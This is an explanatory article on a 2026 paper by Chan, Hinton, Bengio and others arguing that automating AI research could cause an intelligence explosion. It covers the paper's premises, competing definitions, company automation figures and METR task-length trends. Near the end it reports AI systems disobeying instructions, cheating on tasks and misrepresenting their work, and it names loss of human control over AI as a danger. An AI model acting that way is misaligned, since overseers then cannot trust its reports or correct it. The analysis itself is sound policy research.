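# The 2026 Hinton–Bengio paper's argument that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion

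## The paper, its authors and its argument in outline

On 28 September 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy (CASP), at the University of Cambridge, published a short paper titled *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do the work of AI researchers could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress would take months or less, and that governments should prepare for this. "R&D" (research and development) here means the work of building better AI systems.

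The main text fills about eight pages and is followed by 92 references, a supplement with a small mathematical model, and sixteen notes, some of which contain qualifications that matter to the argument. The paper is also on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work. GovAI's web page *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which has the same date, summarizes the paper for readers outside the field.

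### The authors and their interests

"Hinton–Bengio paper" is shorthand for a work by 22 people. Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the first author, and Sören Mindermann, of CASP, is the last. Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto and the Vector Institute) and Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal, the Mila institute and LawZero) are the best known, for research that laid the foundations of present-day AI. Another author, Andrew Barto (University of Massachusetts Amherst), is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

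Among the authors from industry, Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, singles out Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer) and Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic). The economist Anton Korinek lists affiliations with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Dawn Song signed as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that she is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. The authors also include the philosopher Hilary Greaves (Oxford), Christoph Winter (CASP and the Institute for Law & AI), the computer scientist Jeff Clune (University of British Columbia), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and Daniel Eth of the AI Policy Institute. Stan reports that all of them wrote in a personal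 capacity.

Some of those employers are automating AI research themselves. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Authors inside such companies see systems and measurements that outsiders do not. Their companies also stand to gain if investors believe that self-improving AI is close. Yang (2026) reports in *AI面临失控？*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that one start-up in the field has already raised $650 million.

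The paper also proposes reporting duties for AI companies and outside auditors on their premises. Few firms would welcome these measures, so it would be too simple to read the paper as advertising. Yang reports that earlier in September, Pachocki had published an essay hoping that AI companies would voluntarily slow down until they share common safety standards. OpenAI was still pursuing its automated researcher at the time.

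A more practical concern is that much of what anyone knows about the automation of AI research comes from figures that the companies choose to release, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Clark co-wrote one of the Anthropic reports from which the paper takes its figures. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Insiders may know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs there, and the finding fits both explanations equally well.

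Several of the authors also wrote studies that the paper cites as evidence. Eth and Davidson wrote Forethought's 2025 study *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. Davidson, Korinek and two others wrote the 2026 paper that the authors use to argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Clune helped build the automated research pipeline that they present as an early proof of concept. Self-citation is normal in a small field, but these studies are not independent confirmation of the paper's argument.

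The most important number in the argument measures whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better. The estimates of it come from Anson Ho and a co-author, Whitfill, neither of whom signed the paper, though Ho commented on it before publication. Whitfill also co-wrote the study that provides the paper's main evidence against an explosion, on the limits of computing power.

### How developers make and improve a frontier AI system

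A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Its central product is a model, a very large network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers set up a procedure that repeatedly adjusts these connections to improve the model's outputs, rather than writing its abilities by hand as they would with ordinary software.

**Training** is the process that produces a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio, gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry to recognise and write new poems in that style. Six of the paper's authors, including Hinton and Mindermann, also contributed to the report.

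Workers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Training then has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model, for instance with specialist examples or with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Between rounds of post-training, the developer runs evaluations, systematic tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Once the scores are good enough, engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, and release the finished system.

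**Inference** is running the finished model, as when a chatbot draws up a holiday itinerary for a user. The model may work through many intermediate steps before it answers, and developers have found that more computation at this stage often improves its answers.

Training and inference both use **compute**, meaning computing hardware and the amount of calculation it supplies. A laptop uses compute to edit a video. Pre-training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

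An **AI agent** is an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of actions to pursue a goal with little human help. To book a dentist's appointment, an agent might open the clinic's website, compare the free times with the user's calendar and fill in the booking form. Similarly, a research agent edits a program, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next.

Research usually begins with an idea. Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of textbooks and web pages would teach a model the same mathematics with less computation. Someone has to write the code, train a few small models on the old mix and the new one, find out why one of the runs crashed, and compare the scores. The team then has to judge whether a gain in small models will carry over to a model thousands of times larger, which is harder. If they think it will, they use the new mix in the next big training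 run, and if they are wrong, the company has wasted a lot of money.

Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, build datasets and look for ways to improve efficiency. The jobs overlap in practice. At the time of the workshop, in July 2025, AI systems seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding.

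A developer uses the same stock of chips to test ideas, train the next model, serve customers and run AI agents that do research. Human researchers need the chips only for their experiments, but AI researchers are models that also run on them, so adding a thousand AI researchers leaves less compute for the other uses.

### The argument in numbered steps

Chan and colleagues present their case in continuous prose. The numbering below is a reconstruction, which makes it easier to see which part of the argument an objection would weaken.

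1. AI systems will soon do most AI research and development, and possibly all of it.
2. This creates a research workforce that grows as AI software improves.
3. That growth outruns diminishing returns, the tendency of each further advance to need more research effort than the last.
4. No other bottleneck stops the acceleration.

*So an intelligence explosion is possible.*

5. The effects of an intelligence explosion would be enormous.
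6. It would outrun normal policymaking.

*So governments should prepare beforehand.*

Premise 1 is a forecast, and recent events have changed it more than any other part of the argument. According to Dong (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, also for Wallstreetcn, Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. The authors expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research within a few years. They are more guarded about full automation, in which AI systems can do all of it without human labour, and say only that people should take the prospect seriously.

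The difference between automating "most" and "all" of the work matters because any tasks left to people limit how fast a project can go. If a project takes ten months, and one of those months consists of work that only people can do, it will still take at least a month however fast AI systems become at the rest. The calculation behind premise 3 assumes full automation, so it does not directly describe a world in which people still do some of the tasks.

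Premise 2 rests on the fact that a company can run multiple copies of an AI system at once, which it cannot do with a person. Only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today, and according to GovAI's summary, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. This larger workforce would improve the AI software, which would then enlarge the workforce again, since the same chips can run more copies of a more efficient model. A more capable model would also make each copy a better researcher.

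Such a loop need not speed up. If every improvement makes the next one much harder to find, a growing workforce may achieve less and less, and progress will fade. Premise 3 is that this would not happen, at least at first. Historical estimates support the premise, though the authors concede that the data are limited and the model stylised.

The evidence is weaker for premise 4, which combines several claims. Experiments might need more compute than developers have, suitable training data might run short, some tasks might resist automation, and long training runs might delay progress however clever the researchers become. The authors describe the evidence on compute as mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks as indirect, and they say the data problem varies by field. They have no direct evidence on slow processes such as long training runs.

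This is why the authors use the word "possible" in their first conclusion. They refer to "preliminary evidence" from the abstract onwards, and they summarize it as showing that a coherent pathway to an explosion exists and is consistent with what researchers know so far. They don't give a probability for an explosion. They also state that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would trigger one, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. Some news coverage was less careful. Olson writes that, according to the authors, self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, but later explains that they consider it far from certain.

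Stated this modestly, the first conclusion is not eccentric. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the Georgetown workshop broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparation now, though they disagreed widely about how likely it is and whether AI progress would accelerate or level off.

Premises 5 and 6 describe what would follow if an explosion took place. Premise 5 covers benefits as well as dangers, from earlier medical cures to a loss of human control over AI systems. Premise 6 nearly follows from the definition, because a law that takes two years to pass will arrive late if several years of progress happen in a few months.

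The step from there to the final conclusion depends on a judgement about risk. Chan and colleagues think the stakes are high enough that a real possibility of an explosion calls for urgent preparation, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Showing that premise 3 or 4 is unproven therefore does not refute them, because they already say so. An opponent would need to show that an explosion is too unlikely to justify preparing for, or that preparing would do more harm than good. They acknowledge that restrictions could delay the benefits of AI, and that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing down every company except the one it favours.

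## What the authors mean by an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses "advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". They say this would be a qualitative shift from the last few years, when progress was rapid but largely steady.

### The parts of the definition

The intelligence explosion the authors describe is an acceleration in AI progress, rather than in science or the economy as a whole. They think it could transform both as a consequence, but are unsure by how much. They concede that even AI systems that are generally more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

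AI also has to drive the progress. If progress sped up because a government hired 10,000 extra human researchers, that would not be an intelligence explosion, however fast it was. The definition does not require full automation, since "AI-driven" progress can still involve people doing some of the work.

The authors measure an intelligence explosion loosely, by how much time it saves. Fitting years of progress into months could mean fitting two years into eleven months, which is a little more than twice the usual pace, or five years into one month, which is sixty times the usual pace. The word "dramatic" suggests that the authors mean much more than a doubling, and their worked example is a tenfold pace, at which a year's progress takes about five weeks.

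"Otherwise" could refer to progress without AI researchers or to progress in the recent past. Suppose that researchers have already found most of the easy improvements, so that people working alone would make half as much progress next year as they did this year. If AI systems make up the difference, progress next year will be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but no faster than this year. The authors mention a shift from recent progress and use the phrase "today's pace" in the supplement, which indicates that they are comparing with the past. AI that only keeps progress from slowing would therefore not produce an intelligence explosion in their sense.

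The definition doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. An explosion could begin with systems weaker than the best human researchers and end before AI surpassed people at everything. It could even consist largely of efficiency gains, because the authors count doing the same tasks with less compute as progress, alongside new abilities. For example, the definition would cover a case where the cost of running an AI model fell in three months by as much as it would otherwise have fallen in three years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the name for this reason, arguing that a model in which only efficiency grows describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". Ord still finds such models useful as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

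Any intelligence explosion in the authors' sense would eventually reach physical limits, though they do not know how far away those limits are. Their equations, taken literally, imply that infinite labour would yield infinite progress in a finite time, but the authors reject this as impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

### Why steady exponential growth does not count

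In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. People often use "exponential" more loosely to describe anything very fast.

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so developers need half as much compute to reach the same ability. At that pace, efficiency grows 256-fold in three years and another 256-fold in the next three, making training 65,536 times as efficient as at the start. If progress were ten times faster, efficiency would double about every two weeks, and a 256-fold gain would take less than four months.

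This reasoning works only if we count progress in doublings, as the authors do when they measure acceleration by the growth rate of software quality. If we counted absolute gains instead, any steady exponential growth would qualify as acceleration, including that of the past few years.

This difference affects how to interpret the interviews with 25 AI researchers mentioned in the previous section. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, told participants that in an intelligence explosion AI systems build better AI systems, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". "Faster each time" suggests faster-than-exponential growth, while "exponential growth" also fits steady progress. Their definition adds that the process eventually needs no human intervention, which Chan and colleagues do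 not require. A participant who thought an explosion likely may have been picturing something much slower than years of progress happening in months.

### Software and hardware routes

An explosion could come from better hardware, better software or both. Hardware advances give developers more or better chips. The authors define software advances broadly, to include improvements in code, algorithms, training data, the practice environments in which models learn, and the way a company manages its research. In a **software-driven intelligence explosion**, software advances alone are enough, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

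Chan and colleagues concentrate on this kind for two reasons. AI systems are improving quickly at AI research, which makes them better at finding software advances. And a developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured, and new factories take years to build.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and refining an existing one takes much less. It also estimates that factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks but might need a year to produce as many chips as are already in use. Because of these delays, the paper distinguishes a software explosion from an "AI-technology" explosion, which also needs AI-designed chips, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which robots also build the factories and the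 chips.

They consider the slower routes more likely to work. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% for the full stack, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Someone who showed that software alone was too weak would still have to rebut the case for the other routes.

However, those routes might not meet the 2026 definition. If each cycle of the loop requires a new factory that takes years to build, the loop cannot compress years of progress into months until AI has shortened that delay. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by setting no minimum speed, because they regard any choice as "fairly arbitrary".

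### Good's argument and later definitions

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord points out that the argument relies on a repetition Good left unstated, in which each machine builds a better one.

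An explosion does not necessarily follow just because each machine designs a better one. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. No machine is ever more than about 21% better than the human designers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good's "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input holds the loop back. According to a list of definitions in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" is that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

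Chan and colleagues make a weaker claim than I. J. Good did. They say only that an explosion is possible, and the feedback loop they describe can start once AI systems are good at AI research, even if they are still poor at other things.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's idea into a question about returns on investment. If an AI system uses its abilities to improve AI, how much more ability does it gain for the next round? He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, which doubled the neutron level every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough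 to reach 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky calls a return below one a "fizzle" and a return slightly above one a "combustion". He reserves "explosion" for returns well above one that also arrive quickly, without a wait for new chip factories. The 2026 paper focuses on software for a similar reason. But Yudkowsky describes a system that vastly improves its own intelligence, while Chan and colleagues would also count a gradual combustion spread over many AI systems and companies if it became fast enough.

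Other definitions are about technology in general. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked some of them about this argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. On a separate question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that the rate of technological advance would rise dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses a broad measure, a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

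Unlike the 2026 paper's definition, these definitions include numbers, but the numbers measure something else. A researcher who expected AI software to improve rapidly while slow experiments held back medicine and energy could reject the survey's argument and accept that of Chan and colleagues. The survey is therefore weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

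The closest definition to the paper's comes from Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates are the source of the paper's most important number. Cunningham lists their definition as "multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year" through software alone, which is a little easier to satisfy than "months or less".

### Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and the singularity

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An intelligence explosion is one possible result. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people still doing almost all the work to AI doing everything, and includes loops that only raise the pace by some multiple or soon stop.

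Other writers use the term more narrowly. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, Cunningham and a co-author describe the confusion over its meaning. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. Cunningham's list includes two versions used by Jack Clark, one of the 22 authors. In the "maximalist" version an AI system designs its own successor without help, and in the "prosaic" one the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. Either could happen without an explosion, since a system might design its successor alone but take two years to do it.

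Superintelligence is a level of ability. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, defines it as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI could reach that level over several decades at today's pace, without an intelligence explosion.

"Singularity" has several meanings. The writer Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 for a point beyond which old models of the world no longer apply, and the economist William Nordhaus uses it for economic growth above 20% a year. Ord uses the mathematical sense, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen.

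Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in that last sense, and by their definition Chan and colleagues are not writing about one. Although Chan and Cunningham commented on each other's papers, Chan's group still uses the phrase for a few months of rapid progress, while Cunningham's uses it for a mathematical impossibility. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in much the same way.

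### Self-sustaining acceleration

To avoid these confusions, Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2026, analyse **self-sustaining acceleration**, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

The paper's test for an intelligence explosion is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms and *dA/dt* for the speed at which it improves. If a 1% rise in *A* raises *dA/dt* by less than 1%, the growth rate of *A* falls over time. If it raises *dA/dt* by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it raises *dA/dt* by more than 1%, each improvement raises the growth rate, and the acceleration sustains itself.

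In a note, Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. If the number of people and chips is fixed, only better AI can speed up AI progress.

Self-sustaining acceleration is not sufficient for an intelligence explosion, because it can be very weak. If the elasticity stays at 1.01, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power 0.01, so *A* would have to grow by a factor of 10<sup>100</sup> for progress to become ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a factor of roughly 10<sup>13</sup> before it reached effective physical limits. Even if the acceleration sustained itself up to those limits, progress would be only about 35% faster, which is far too little to compress years of progress into months.

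Davidson and colleagues note that an explosion could happen without continued acceleration, if replacing people with AI made progress much faster and the pace then stayed level. At a steady ten times the earlier pace, three years of progress would take less than four months, which meets the 2026 paper's definition. Their point is compatible with the claim that acceleration is necessary if the acceleration only has to last while the pace is climbing. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this, since their condition can hold for a time and then stop holding.

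### Hard cases

If AI doubled the pace of progress and the speed-up then stopped, two years of advances would take twelve months. That would barely satisfy Ho and Whitfill's wording, because twelve months is a strained reading of "months or less" and a doubling is hardly a dramatic break in a field that already moves fast. It would most naturally count as a valuable speed-up rather than an intelligence explosion.

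A tenfold pace that lasts six weeks is fast enough to qualify, but it yields only sixty weeks of progress, or about fourteen months, rather than the required two years. Reaching two years at that pace would take more than ten weeks. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and explain how they might end. AI could rapidly improve some of the algorithms that training depends on, until the ones it cannot improve limit further progress. An algorithm could also reach its ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient. Excluding short spurts makes sense in a definition, but it would be little help to a government four weeks into one, when nobody could know whether it would last another two weeks or two years.

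If investors buy a company ten times as many chips and its research speeds up, AI is not driving the speedup. If AI systems design the chips, or robots build the factories, the result could be an intelligence explosion, though not a software-driven one. Buying chips with revenue from AI services is an intermediate case. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a feedback loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and they think it already operates in individual firms. Chan and colleagues do not say whether "AI-driven" covers progress funded by this revenue. A developer would probably buy more chips and use better AI systems for research at the same time, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much each had contributed.

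If an AI system were far better than any mathematician but AI as a whole kept improving at its old pace, the definition would clearly exclude this case, because it is a high level of ability in one field. The authors say that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it became superhuman generally.

It is unclear whether the "narrow" acceleration described by Cunningham and colleagues would count as an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI keeps getting better at making algorithms efficient, and perhaps at other tasks with easily checked answers, while the abilities that matter to most of the economy improve steadily. Algorithms might gain years' worth of efficiency in months, but AI's usefulness to a hospital or a building firm would grow at its usual pace.

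### The missing measure

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report data to help governments detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. In a note to the proposal, they write that defining an explosion precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work". They also find it frustratingly unclear how to weigh gains in efficiency against new abilities.

There are arguments for leaving the term loosely defined. Yudkowsky observes that people could sensibly ask why fire is hot before they knew what fire was, and that an early definition of fire as the release of phlogiston, which does not exist, would only have built a mistake into the question. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a regulatory threshold becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract risk that people worry about.

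That defence is reasonable for a research question but weaker for a policy. The authors want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, but "dramatic" progress is too vague a trigger for officials to act on. The vagueness also makes the central claim harder to test. A pace slightly more than twice today's is much easier to believe than one sixty times as fast, and evidence for the modest version can seem to support the extreme one.

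The authors' statement that AI has not yet reached the trigger point has a related weakness. They base it on a threshold from Cunningham and colleagues, which marks the point where the acceleration of AI progress becomes self-sustaining. Crossing that threshold would not show that progress would ever be fast enough to count as an explosion.

A usable test for an intelligence explosion would need an index of AI ability, a baseline and a period. For instance, the test could be whether AI makes two years' worth of gains, at the 2024–2026 rate, within six months. Cunningham and colleagues name two common candidates for the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and consider both flawed. Even a perfect index could confirm an explosion only after those gains had happened. To get an earlier warning, governments would have to track the causes, beginning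 with how much of the research AI systems already do.

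## How much AI research is automated, and whether progress has sped up

The forecast that AI systems will do most AI research within a few years rests on figures that AI companies publish about their own work, and on tests of how long a task an AI system can complete. Both measures have risen steeply since 2025. But showing that progress has sped up takes separate evidence, because a company could hand nearly all its coding to AI and still improve its models at the old pace if coding had never limited that pace.

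### What the company figures count

The best-known number comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. They report that as of May, Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs itself.

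The 80% figure counts lines of code that reach production. Favaro and Clark add in a footnote that Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Even for production code, 80% is probably a little low, since other software, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. But the figure doesn't measure who made the decisions behind the code. If an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run is unstable and then tells Claude which forty lines to change, all forty count as Claude's.

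Chan and colleagues cite a later figure that relates more closely to premise 1. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each task on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.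 The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic concluded that Claude "leads" about 26% of the work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%, but found no work that Claude does with full autonomy.

An AI system therefore judged how much AI systems do, based on what the staff had written down. That method could easily miss human thinking, since an idea someone has on the way home isn't recorded in Slack. The steepness of the rise also depends partly on where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls. If many tasks were just below that line in March, a modest gain in autonomy would have moved them all above it by August. The rise from 1% to 26% is evidence of a change, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in five months.

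Anthropic also had a policy purpose in publishing the figures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that they appeared days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and that Anthropic hopes other companies will measure themselves the same way. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check the numbers.

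Other developers have published less that can be checked. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that AI assists "practically all parts of the company", and Google as reporting that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Both statements could describe an engineer who asks a chatbot one question or a team that delegates a whole project. Chan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, as part of their evidence that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks lasting seconds in 2023. They describe the companies' voluntary reporting overall as incomplete and uneven.

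### The length of task AI can complete

The paper's forecast uses a measure from METR, an AI evaluation organisation. METR's March 2025 report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, the researchers timed experts on a set of tasks and ran AI systems on the same tasks.

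METR's time horizons measure the length of a task by how long it would take a human. Favaro and Clark describe an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, but an engineer would have needed two or three days, so the task counts as two or three days long on METR's scale.

The horizon of Anthropic's best model was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Chan and colleagues note that the horizon of the best systems doubled roughly every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They calculate that if the faster trend continues, AI systems will be able to complete projects that take several months by mid-2028.

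That date depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose AI could complete eight-hour tasks in September 2026. Twenty-one months later, it could complete 1,024-hour tasks if the length doubled every three months, but only 64-hour tasks if it doubled every seven.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), raises the estimate of what AI can already do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

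| Starting point | Doubling time | Task length in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours in September 2026 | 3 months | about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work |
| 8 hours in September 2026 | 7 months | 64 hours, or less than two weeks |
| 40 hours in November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 1,550 hours, or nine months |
| 40 hours in November 2026 | 7 months | about 260 hours, or six and a half weeks |

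With the November figures, the paper's forecast looks slightly cautious, and even if growth returned to the old trend, AI would reach projects of more than a month. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the figures METR released in January 2026, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It expected growth to slow back to the old trend in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. That slowdown has not happened so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

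The individual estimates are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the tests contain few very long tasks, and that for many of those METR has guessed how long a person would take instead of timing someone. The estimate of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra's own record suggests that cautious forecasts can be as misleading as hyped ones. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

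A 40-hour horizon also does not make an AI system as useful as an employee for a week. The measure requires success only half the time, which is less reliable than an employee needs to be. Favaro and Clark note that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, although the tasks are shorter. Most of the tasks come from software engineering. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people who share the chart often take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers, a much broader claim than METR's data can support.

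### Whether coding skill becomes research skill

The extrapolation supports premise 1 only if skill at long, well-defined tasks carries over to research. Many of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 thought it would. Seventeen described a path on which AI first speeds up programmers, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles. A scientist at a frontier company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D".

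The 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study disagreed about when AI would reach each stage and what would follow, with the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. But only two objected to discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and twenty named that automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably makes the idea look more widely accepted than it is, because 182 people were invited and 25 agreed to take part, seven of whom Field and colleagues had found by searching for published work on self-improvement and related subjects.

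Participants in four of the interviews said the change to watch for was AI moving from software tasks of an hour or two to research projects of more than 40 hours. AI systems reached 40 hours about fourteen months later, but mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Their record is much weaker on other parts of research, such as choosing which question to work on and deciding whether a surprising result means anything.

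METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI ability for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by rewarding correct answers works well in mathematics and coding but is difficult when it takes months to learn whether a research direction was good.

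METR found the same weakness in individual models. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but that on an open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR judged it unlikely to be able to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better on tasks with checkable answers, though METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its AI capabilities index.

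Chan and colleagues concede that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also accept that a system with a high test score may not make anyone more productive, and cite a study which found that programmers would reject many AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test.

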